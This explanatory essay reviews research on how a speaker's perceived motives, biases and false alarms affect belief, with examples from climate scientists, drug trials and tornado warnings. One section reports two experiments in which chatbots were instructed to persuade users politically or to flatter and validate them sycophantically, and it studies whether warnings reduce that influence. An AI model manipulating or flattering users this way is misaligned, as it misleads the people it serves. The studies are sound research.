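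Findings differ on whether a distrusted source can make a claim less believable than silence would. Collins and colleagues found that unreliable sources lowered people's ratings of a claim. In Kumkale and Albarracín's review, people who had just read a doubted message still agreed with it more than people who had read nothing, by 0.19 standard deviations. The results may differ because Collins and colleagues used short claims, whereas the messages in the review averaged about 500 words and five arguments, some of which could persuade a reader regardless of who wrote them.

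### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

The Yale students already had opinions of Pravda, so the experiment could not separate their possible reasons for distrusting it. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated such reasons in 1978, in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. Their design used an invented political dispute, as Wood (1978) recounts in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*.

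Participants read about a small town in the American West whose largest company had to change how it disposed of its waste. Changing quickly might cause the company financial trouble, and changing slowly might permanently ruin the local river. The description was balanced enough that participants started out neutral. They then read part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side.

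The speech always took that side, but the researchers varied what readers knew about the speaker's situation. In some versions they described his background, which lay with either industrial or environmental interests. In others they described his audience, which was either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism. Each kind of information gave readers a different reason for doubt:

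- A *knowledge bias* is a listener's belief that the source's own view of the facts is distorted. A lawyer who has spent years among environmentalists may sincerely overrate the danger to the river.
- A *reporting bias* is a listener's belief that the source knows the facts but will not report them straight. A candidate facing a room of environmentalists may tell them what they want to hear.

When the lawyer's speech matched what readers expected from his background, they thought he was sincere but misguided, and he persuaded them less than a lawyer who spoke against his background. When it matched what his audience wanted to hear, they thought he was both misguided and insincere, and he again persuaded them less than a lawyer who spoke against his audience's wishes. If a former industry lawyer defends the river, or a candidate defends it in front of the company's workers, neither background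 nor audience explains the speech, so readers infer that the facts prompted it.

This pattern combines discounting with its opposite, which Harold Kelley called *augmentation*. For example, if a gardener's lawn stays wet through a drought, she gives the sprinkler more credit than usual.

If the heater firm proved its sincerity, it would remove only one of the two doubts. Suppose a court made the firm publish internal emails, and these showed that its managers really did think the old thermostat was dangerous. Owners could no longer accuse them of lying, but could still say that people who had spent two years designing a replacement were bound to think badly of the original.

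Comparing a speaker who fits expectations with one who defies them doesn't show how much of the difference comes from suspicion of the first and how much from surprise at the second. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that included a speaker about whom people had no expectations. A speaker who argued as expected was slightly less credible than this one but just as persuasive. If that result is typical, much of the difference in the mayoral experiment came from the added influence of defying expectations. The result seems to conflict with Kumkale and Albarracín's finding that distrust lowers persuasion, but their review included sources with much worse reputations than a speaker who merely has a known opinion.

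Wood also expected the bonus to have a limit. Readers of the mayoral speech started out neutral, so they could easily accept that the facts might support protecting the river. People who strongly reject a position may doubt that the facts could lead anyone to hold it, and will look for some other bias to explain it. They could respond the same way to a warning about a danger that most people think absurd, even if the source has nothing to gain.

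### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Participants read an argument from either a criminal or a prosecutor for giving courts and prosecutors more power or less. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued for less power. When he argued for more, against his own interest, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

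A criminal who demands harsher courts is making a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms the person who makes it, and a Bayesian listener should respond to it in much the same way. If he privately thought the courts were harsh enough, he would have little reason to demand harsher ones, so the demand is good evidence that he believes what he says. It is weaker evidence that he is right, since he may know little about the courts as a whole.

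The listener must also know what is in the speaker's interest, and for organisations this is often unclear. When the firm recalled its best-selling heater, the recall looked like an expensive act that only a real fault could justify. After the column about the new model, it looked like a sales campaign. The facts about the thermostat hadn't changed, but the recall now made the firm less credible instead of more.

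### How people combine bias with expertise

Most organisations that warn of a technical danger have both expertise and a stake in what people believe. A heater firm, for example, understands its own cables better than any consumer group does, but it also has more to gain or lose from what people think of them. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, studied how people weigh a source's expertise against its self-interest.

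In one experiment, 121 students valued hypothetical used cars. For most cars, they saw a guide price, an estimate from someone who had spent half an hour inspecting and driving the car, or both. This person was an ordinary driver, someone with some training in car repair, or an expert mechanic, and was a friend of the seller, the buyer, or neither. The students were told that the seller's friend might be optimistic about the car and that the buyer's friend might dwell on its faults.

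Possible bias from a source's friendships mattered more to students when the source was an expert mechanic than when the source was an amateur. Of the 70 students who judged fair prices, only seven gave judgments that contradicted this finding more often than they supported it.

A model that Birnbaum and Stegner fitted to the answers explains why. Students behaved as if they first corrected an estimate for bias and then averaged it with whatever else they knew, giving experts more weight. A $500 estimate from the seller's friend counted as about $459, and the same figure from the buyer's friend counted as about $538. Suppose the guide price is $450 and an expert mechanic who is friendly with the seller says $500. With the fitted values for students judging a fair price, the model gives

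(0.08 × 368 + 1 × 446 + 2.77 × 459) ÷ (0.08 + 1 + 2.77) = 454.

The first term is a faint prior idea of what a car is worth, the second is the guide price as students treated it, and the third is the mechanic's corrected estimate with a weight of 2.77. The same calculation for other sources gives these values:

| Who says the car is worth $500 | Ordinary driver | Expert mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| Friend of the seller | $448 | $454 |
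| Friend of neither | $463 | $490 |
| Friend of the buyer | $481 | $510 |

Changing who the source was friends with moved the valuation by about $32 for an ordinary driver and $56 for an expert. The correction for bias was the same size in both cases, but it affected the valuation more when the source's estimate had more weight. Bias also reduced that weight, from 4.33 for an independent expert to 2.77 for the seller's friend. As a result, an independent expert raised the valuation well above the guide price, while an expert friend of the seller hardly changed it.

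A second piece of information reduced the effect of bias. The source's friendship changed students' judgement of a fair price by an average of $77 when they had only the estimate, and by $47 when they also had the guide price. Like the consumer group in the heater example, the guide price gave the listener something to rely on besides the interested party's word.

In a further experiment, 60 students valued cars from three points of view. They marked down an estimate from the seller's friend by about $34 when they took the buyer's side and $35 when they tried to be neutral, but by only $15 when they took the seller's side. People apparently see less bias in those who share their interests, so the heater firm's customers and shareholders might interpret the same recall differently.

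Birnbaum and Stegner suggest that, under the model, a nuclear power company's scientist who says that reactors are unsafe might change more minds than an independent scientist who says the same. They did not test this example. Their experiments used prices, which a listener can correct by subtracting an amount such as $40. She can't adjust an instruction to unplug a heater in this way, so she may only be able to give it less weight.

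### When people think about motives at all

In the experiments on the mayor and the used cars, researchers told participants the relevant facts about the source. In ordinary life, listeners have to notice a possible motive themselves and then decide how to interpret it.

The psychologist Steven Fein studied suspicion in *Effects of Suspicion on Attributional Thinking and the Correspondence Bias* (1996). He defined it as a state in which a person actively considers several rival explanations of someone's behaviour. People usually take an essay as evidence of what its writer believes, even when they know someone else assigned the position. When Fein gave readers a reason to suspect an ulterior motive, such as a wish to please somebody, they drew weaker conclusions about the writer's real opinion.

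On this definition, a suspicious owner is still considering whether the thermostat was dangerous, the firm wanted to clear its shelves, or both. She is close to the owner in the Bayesian example who thinks there is a 20% chance that the firm is self-serving. She believes the next warning less than she otherwise would, but good evidence could still convince her. An owner who has concluded that the recall was a sales ploy has stopped weighing explanations and would be much harder to persuade.

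Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani's *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000) showed that weighing explanations for someone's behavior takes attention. Participants considered scenes in which a salesperson flattered a shopper. They took the role of either the shopper, who had to think about what to buy during the conversation, or an onlooker, who was free to wonder about the compliments. When the motive was obvious, people in both roles thought the salesperson less sincere. When it was less obvious, the shoppers were less likely to think of it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the onlookers did. The columnist could therefore change many minds using public information, because few owners would have bothered to compare the dates of the recall and the launch themselves.

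Attentive listeners examine the argument more closely, which can help the speaker. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had students read a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. The study tested likability rather than honesty, but the result suggests that people with a stake in the question may judge a warning more by its content. Owners of a recalled heater, for example, might study the details of the fault, while casual readers of the news rely on their opinion of the firm. This only helps if the owners can understand the details.

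### Two experiments with AI persuaders

Researchers can control a chatbot's aim directly by writing it into its instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports on 3,208 Americans who, across two experiments, discussed a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read a notice explaining that such systems can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side their chatbot would argue.

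Without a notice, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot was pushing. The notices cut this movement by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. When the results were pooled in points rather than percentages, the reduction was a modest 2.1 points. Naming the chatbot's specific aim did not reduce the movement significantly more than the general notice did, which fits Fein's account. Once people have a reason to consider a speaker's motives, they may not need to know exactly what those motives are.

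The participants believed the chatbot less, but their trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. The question was about generative AI as a whole, though, so they may well have lost some trust in the chatbot they had just talked to.

Another experiment seems to show the reverse. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw a banner above the chat with a warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".

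That banner lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. People also thought it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But their belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08, which was not statistically significant, and their willingness to make up after the quarrel hardly changed. A stronger banner, which added that such validation harms relationships and well-being, was no more effective.

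The gap between trust and influence may be smaller than the paper's title implies. The result is compatible with a fall of up to 0.19 in people's belief that they were right, about the same as the fall in trust. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the data for the shorter banner cannot rule out an effect of that size on either measure of influence. Everyone talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of its influence the banner removed, and a fall of 0.08 could be a large share if that influence was small.

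Ibrahim and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap, if it is real. The banner may have changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how understood it made them feel, and that feeling may be what influenced them. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. The two experiments also gave people different things to resist. One chatbot argued against what most participants thought, and a notice gave them a reason to keep their opinions. The other told people they had behaved well, so resisting it would have meant giving up a welcome conclusion.

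Warnings rarely flatter the people who receive them. Owners don't want to hear that a cable may catch fire, and suspicion of the firm gives them a convenient reason to ignore the warning. The experiment on political persuasion is therefore probably the better guide to how people would respond, although its participants were resisting policy arguments rather than evidence of danger.

These experiments suggest that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring belief. Koeske and Crano's speaker lost credibility without losing influence, and the political chatbots became less influential even though trust in AI held steady. If a safety action lowers a firm's credibility, owners are more likely to disbelieve its later warnings, but a survey showing a ten-point drop in the firm's trust rating would not show how many owners would doubt its next warning.

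### What one-message experiments leave out

In nearly all these experiments, participants receive a single message and then say what they think of it. In the heater story, people judge a firm's motives for one action and apply that judgement to a warning about something else a year later. The experiments show that suspicion of a speaker can weaken the message that the suspicion is about. They provide much less evidence that the suspicion spreads to a new message on another subject, or that it lasts through a year of other news.

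Most of the speakers also have no history with the people judging them. The lawyer and the mechanic are fictional, so participants must judge them from a sentence or two, often about bias. An owner who has used the firm's kettles for ten years can also draw on that experience, which might protect the firm or make an apparent betrayal feel worse. Pravda did have a history with its readers, but Hovland and Weiss did not study how its reputation had formed.

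The participants and settings are also unusual. University students made up 88% of the data sets that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed, and 94% presented the message in a laboratory or classroom, where people read what the researcher gives them. At home, someone who distrusts the sender can throw a warning letter away unopened. The two chatbot experiments recruited adults online, but they also required participants to complete the conversation.

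Participants in most of this research had little at stake. They gave opinions about cinemas or a stranger's car, and faced no consequences for being wrong. Most of the researchers also measured opinions rather than actions, although the housing experiment by Orchinik and Rand included a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. People might give a suspect warning more weight if ignoring it could cause a house fire, or they might unplug a heater despite telling a researcher that they didn't believe the warning about it.

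In a closer test, researchers would send several thousand households a recall notice and, a few weeks later, send half of them a column questioning the firm's reasons for the recall. Months later, the researchers would send every household a warning about a different product, ask how likely people thought the danger was, and check whether they had unplugged the product. Including both safe and dangerous products would also show whether people were wrong to doubt the warning.

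## Experiments on climate scientists and industry-funded drug trials

Most people already have some opinion of climate scientists and drug companies and their motives. Experiments on these sources are therefore closer to real warnings than an experiment on a fictional candidate for mayor, although the individual scientists are usually invented.

*Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes two concerns they have about campaigning for policies: that the public may stop believing scientists, and that colleagues may doubt a campaigner's objectivity. The experiments address only the first concern because they test how the public reacts.

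### Informing and persuading

Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012), in *Communicating climate science*, led some people to believe that climate scientists aim to inform the public about the consequences of climate change, and others that scientists aim to persuade the public to act in a particular way. Those who thought scientists aimed to inform trusted them more and were more willing to change their behaviour.

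A second experiment, which also varied the message, complicated this result. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) report in *Controversy matters* that a purely informative message raised trust among people who expected scientists to inform, but lowered it among people who expected them to persuade. A persuasive message had the opposite effects. People seem to have objected to a mismatch between the aim they expected and the message they got, rather than to persuasion itself. Those who expect persuasion but hear only neutral information may well suspect a hidden agenda.

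In a study published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and then one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from a report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to a call for limits on emissions from coal plants, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and the drop was slight.

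About 200 people read each post. Comparing two groups of that size gives only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a loss of 0.15 standard deviations, so a loss that small could easily have gone unnoticed. The posts were also mild. One of Kotcher's co-authors explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson was only promoting an interview, which participants never saw, and that participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. The climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to mistake them for "a green light".

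Beall and colleagues, who included Kotcher, then tested whether the proposed remedy matters. They showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper opinion piece in which Wilson described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions ended there, while in others he also called for a law most people would accept, such as signs about hand-washing, or a more controversial one, such as compulsory flu vaccination. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) found errors in their data and revised some of the figures in *Correction*. The numbers here are the revised ones.

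Calling for compulsory flu vaccination lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. Calling for a controversial law on severe weather raised it by 0.26, and calling for one on climate change made no difference. The milder proposals on severe weather and climate change each raised it by about 0.3 points.

Participants also rated Wilson's motives. Every proposal made him seem keener to persuade people, including the ones that raised his credibility. The call for compulsory vaccination also made him seem more political, less impartial and less interested in serving the public. Across all four topics, participants found him more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public and less credible if they thought he wanted to promote himself. The experiment did not assign the motives at random, so people who disliked compulsory vaccination may simply have rated both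 his motives and his credibility lower. Still, the results suggest that attaching an unpopular remedy to a warning people would otherwise accept can reduce the credibility of the person giving it.

### Scientists who protest

Two recent experiments on street protest seem to contradict each other. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) had 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. An invented environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest in one version and joined it in another, while in a third only ordinary citizens took part. Readers found Fraser no less credible after joining a protest than after endorsing one, and the protest did not lower the credibility of environmental scientists in general.

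*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) did find that people judged activist scientists less favorably. In the first study, 491 people read profiles of two scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. They rated the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They again rated the activist less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the activist's field less.

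The comparisons differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Thürmer and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment included no scientist who stayed out of the protest. Fraser took the protesters' side in both versions, so if taking sides reduces credibility, Fraser would have lost credibility in both. Reading two profiles one after the other probably also made people notice a difference they would miss in ordinary life.

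In the first of Thürmer's studies, the activist scientist not only attended rallies regularly but also said in the profile that the research was closely aligned with personal passions and politics, with no strong divide between the two. That is close to admitting a knowledge bias, and readers might have given a lower rating to a scientist who said the same thing but didn't attend rallies. The study can't separate the effect of the rallies from the effect of the admission.

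Protest can also make a danger seem more serious. Thürmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which American college students worried more about climate change after reading an article by a scientist who engaged in activism than after reading one by a scientist who only taught. An arrest for protesting increased their worry further and did not make the scientist seem less credible. The arrest may work as a *costly signal*, an act too burdensome for an insincere source to imitate. But the students leaned left and strongly supported environmental action, so they were unlikely to suspect the scientist's motives.

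Together, these studies suggest that scientists usually lose little credibility by advocating, and that an experiment can miss this loss if it uses small groups or compares two scientists who have both taken a side. The loss seems to depend more on what scientists propose than on whether they propose anything.

### Advisers who ignore their own advice

Conduct that contradicts the advice does much more damage. In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advised the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport, and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. When someone asked about his own home, he described either a modest house with efficient appliances or a large one with a high energy bill and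 no efficient appliances.

On a scale from −1 to +1, his average credibility was 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one. The same researchers had found a similar gap in 2016, with scores of 0.55 and 0.00.

The scale exaggerates the loss of trust because two of its six items were about the researcher's behaviour: whether it was consistent with his advice, and whether he had good reasons for it. If answers to both items swung from "agree" to "disagree", they would account for 0.33 of the 0.44-point gap. The average swing was probably smaller, and the other items covered his sincerity, his authority and the quality of his advice, so some real loss of trust seems likely.

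People's support for the policies changed much less. It was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the researcher had the large house, and for renewable energy the difference was only 0.07, which could be due to chance. Listeners might still support a policy such as better trains even if they think the researcher is a hypocrite.

Participants seem to have reasoned that if the researcher believed his own advice, he would follow it. His high energy bill is reasonable evidence about his sincerity but almost none about whether a carbon tax would reduce emissions. Participants could instead have given him credit for speaking against his own interest, since he would pay more than most people under a carbon tax.

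People also did not penalise the scientist in proportion to the harm. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* notes that participants in the earlier research were more sensitive to a scientist's energy use at home than to flying, although flying adds far more to a researcher's carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excuse flying because they see it as part of the job. If so, this would be discounting in the scientist's favour, because an employer's demands are another plausible explanation for the flights.

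Researchers who changed their habits seemed to regain most of their lost credibility. A separate study with 1,772 participants described a researcher who used to fly constantly or waste energy at home. In the versions where he had since reformed, participants found him about as credible as researchers who had always had low carbon footprints. Even a partial reform, such as changing the light bulbs and turning down the thermostat, was enough.

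However, participants learned about the waste and the reform in the same short paragraph, so they never had time to distrust him. The study shows that people forgive a past fault when they hear about the remedy at once, but not that a heater firm could win back owners who had spent a year believing its recall was a sales ploy.

### Paid, dishonest or careless

A large energy bill is embarrassing, but it gives a scientist no reason to misreport the evidence. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, tested accusations closer to the suspicion in the heater story. They gave 439 students, and then 199 adults from across the United States, a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, including one that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

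Some claims came with an extra sentence stating, for example, that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years, had fabricated data, or had a reputation among colleagues for sloppiness. Participants rated their belief in the claim on a six-point scale, and the researchers measured how far belief fell below the average rating for the same claim without the extra sentence.

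| What readers learned | Fall among students | Fall among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist fabricated data for this claim | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
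| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The differences among the top four rows could be due to chance, and so could the small falls in the bottom two. A consulting fee therefore did about as much harm as proven fraud. This surprised the researchers, who had expected attacks on the data to do more harm than a conflict of interest.

Readers should have treated the two accusations differently, because a study with invented data is worthless, while a paid consultant may have run a good one. But the rating scale may have hidden the difference. For one claim, the average rating with no extra sentence was 3.03, only slightly on the favourable side of the 3.5 midpoint. A 0.6-point drop in belief is enough to take a reader from mild belief to none, so worse accusations could hardly lower it further.

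Fabrication in an earlier paper is the accusation most relevant to later warnings. It reduced belief in a new claim by at least as much as fabrication in support of that claim, so the effect of dishonesty clearly carried over from one statement to the next. But an official ethics committee had established the dishonesty, whereas the heater owners have only a columnist's suggestion.

Doubts about competence hardly mattered, which fits the pattern hinted at in Hovland and Weiss's 1951 results. The wording may partly explain this, because it presented the fraud and the fees as facts but the sloppiness only as colleagues' opinion.

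### Who paid for the drug trial

Doctors can judge a study's methods better than most readers can, so they might rely less on who paid for it. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* reports that each doctor read three summaries, which varied in the rigour of the trial (low, medium or high) and in the funder: a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or none mentioned. Rigour covered features such as randomisation, blinding, sample size and length of follow-up, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). NEJM Clinician adds that in the company-funded versions, the lead author also had financial ties to the company.

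A trial's rigour and its funding both affected whether doctors were willing to prescribe the drug. Compared with medium rigour, high rigour multiplied the odds that they were willing by 3.07, and low rigour multiplied them by 0.64. Company funding multiplied the odds by 0.52 compared with NIH funding, and by 0.68 compared with no mention of a funder. If 50 in 100 doctors were willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34 would be willing after an identical trial funded by a company.

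Rigour mattered more than funding overall. Going from high to low rigour divided the odds by 4.8, while going from NIH to company funding divided them by 1.9. If the two effects simply multiply, doctors would still prefer a high-rigour company trial to a medium-rigour NIH one. But they would rate a medium-rigour company trial slightly below a low-rigour NIH one, which is hard to justify from the evidence they were given.

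Experiments in Europe found no clear effect of naming the funder. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. The summary either didn't mention funding, named the company, or named the company and listed the authors' ties to it. Confidence in the conclusion was 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale with the fullest disclosure than with none, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. The team had planned the study to detect only a large effect, so the result doesn't rule out an effect like Kesselheim's. French doctors may also have assumed that a company paid for any trial of a new drug, in which case they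 learned nothing new from seeing it named.

A 2019 experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results*, also found that disclosing company funding made no difference to how they judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive result, whoever had paid for it. The paper calls this a striking contrast with psychiatrists' attitudes towards the industry. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug representatives, or money from a drug company, found the trial more credible, much as Birnbaum and Stegner's students, when they took the seller's side, saw less bias in the seller's friend.

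### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The next table gives the main results in standard deviations. Barnes and colleagues reported theirs in this form. The figure for Thürmer and colleagues is the one they used to plan their second study, and the others are approximate conversions from published scores, margins of error or odds. Because the designs and questions differ, only large differences between rows are meaningful.

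| Study | What people learned | What they judged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attari and colleagues | Adviser wastes energy at home | Adviser's credibility | −1.0 |
| Attari and colleagues | Adviser wastes energy at home | Most of the policies he advocated | −0.2 |
| Barnes and colleagues | Scientist has a conflict of interest | The scientist's claim | −0.4 (students), −0.6 (adults) |
| Barnes and colleagues | Scientist committed fraud in an earlier paper | The scientist's claim | −0.6 (students), −0.7 (adults) |
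| Kesselheim and colleagues | Trial had low rather than high rigour | Willingness to prescribe | −0.9 |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | A company rather than the NIH paid | Willingness to prescribe | −0.4 |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | A company paid and authors had ties to it | Confidence in the conclusion | −0.15 (could be chance) |
| Beall and colleagues | Scientist wants compulsory flu vaccination | Scientist's credibility | −0.3 |
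| Beall and colleagues | Scientist wants a mild law on climate change | Scientist's credibility | +0.2 |
| Thürmer and colleagues | Scientist attends climate rallies | Scientist's reputation | −0.15 |

Financial ties reduced belief in a claim more than activism reduced a scientist's reputation. This may be because a consulting fee gives someone a reason to misreport the facts, while joining a march at least suggests that the scientist cares about the issue. As in the chatbot experiments, trust ratings were a poor measure of influence. The climate adviser's wasteful home reduced his credibility five times as much as it reduced support for most of his policies.

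### Was the doctors' suspicion justified?

The doctors in Kesselheim's study had good reasons for some suspicion. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues cite several studies in which company-funded trials reported positive conclusions more often than other trials. They also cite internal documents, made public through lawsuits, showing that companies had selectively reported favourable results. The Incidental Economist points out that readers can't see withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting, so it is rational to trust company trials less if these problems are more common in them. But examples of misconduct don't show how much more common these problems are in company trials, or how much less readers should trust those trials.

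Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, which published the study, took the opposite view in an editorial titled "Believe the Data". He argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design and conduct rather than by its funder.

But a company can choose which of its well-designed trials to publish, as the heater firm could with its cable tests. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a well-run trial gives a positive result 90% of the time if it works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. One positive trial raises the chance that the drug works to 95%. If the company instead runs three such trials and publishes only the best, a useless drug will produce a positive result 14% of the time, so a positive published trial raises the chance to only 88%. The summary looks equally rigorous either way, so a doctor who suspects hidden trials should be less confident,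 though only slightly in this example.

However, the doctors rated company trials lower by a similar amount at every level of rigour. MDedge's *Just Say No to Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports this as one of Kesselheim's concerns. A company could quietly repeat a small, short trial until it got the result it wanted, but it would struggle to pay for several large, long ones and keep the failures secret. The doctors therefore probably should have lowered their ratings less for the most rigorous trials.

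The drug companies in these experiments were also claiming that their products worked. A company that warned of a dangerous side effect would be speaking against its own interest, so doctors who doubt its claims of success might still believe the warning, but none of these experiments tested this.

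## False alarms in weather warnings

A government weather service earns nothing when people shelter from a storm, so few people have reason to think it warns them for its own benefit. But about three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The record of these warnings therefore shows how much error alone weakens people's responses.

### The false alarm ratio

The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that are false alarms. If a forecaster issues 10 tornado warnings and no tornado touches down after 7 of them, the ratio is 70%. This differs from the chance of a warning when there is no danger. The sincere heater firm warned about only 10% of its safe cables, but its false alarm ratio was 50% because most cables were safe.

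The ratio also leaves out missed events. If two more tornadoes strike without warning, the forecaster has warned of only three out of five. Forecasters can miss fewer tornadoes by warning on weaker evidence, but they will then issue more false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) analyses this trade-off with signal detection theory, which measures forecasters' skill at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones separately from how much evidence they require before they warn.

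Suppose that 1,000 storms look threatening and 100 of them produce tornadoes. A forecaster scores the evidence for each storm. The scores for storms with and without tornadoes each follow a bell curve, and the storms with tornadoes score 1.2 standard deviations higher on average. Brooks and Correia also assume that one storm in ten produces a tornado, and a gap of 1.2 fits their estimate of forecasters' skill in 2008–11.

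| Score needed for a warning | Tornadoes warned of | Tornadoes missed | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79 | 21 | 310 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 66 | 34 | 191 | 74% |
| 1.2 | 50 | 50 | 104 | 68% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.2 avoids 87 false alarms and misses 16 more tornadoes, but lowers the false alarm ratio by only about seven points.

The US National Weather Service seems to have made roughly this change in 2012. The share of tornadoes it warned of in advance fell from about two-thirds to half by 2016. The false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Brooks and Correia found no sign that forecasters had become less skilful. They think the change was a response to calls for fewer false alarms after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri,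 in 2011. The Weather Service had concluded that frequent sirens had made many Joplin residents complacent.

Whether this tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms and missed tornadoes each do, and Brooks and Correia knew of no attempt to estimate that. Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak. But the case for the change also assumes that people respond better when fewer warnings are false, and the evidence for that is mixed.

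### Cancelled threats and repeat evacuations

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory for his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened volunteers with something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, then cancelled the threat and later made another. People were less afraid the second time. But they could rely only on the word of the experimenter, who also decided whether to carry out the threat. People under a hurricane warning, by contrast, can look at the sky, ring a neighbour and think back to the last storm.

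Research on hurricanes has often found people more forgiving of false alarms. In 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the Carolina coast within two months of each other. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents decided whether to leave, and reported in 1998 that an unnecessary evacuation did little to put people off the next one. LeClerc, in the psychology dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), also takes from their work that residents preferred to rely on their own tolerance for risk and felt that official orders ignored their circumstances. A family that stays may therefore believe the warning but judge that its brick house on high ground is safe enough.

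LeClerc also cites a 1991 analysis suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again. But a 2006 study found that earlier false alarms often contributed to people's decisions to stay.

### False alarms and tornado deaths

If false alarms make people ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people in places where more warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested this on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. The study used regression to compare casualties in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors including the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came.

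An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on the definition of the ratio used. A tornado that would kill 10 people on average would kill 11 to 13 in an area where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

These results also suggest that the change in 2012 was unlikely to save lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties by about the same amount. To reduce deaths, the Weather Service would therefore need better forecasts, not just a different balance between false alarms and warning times.

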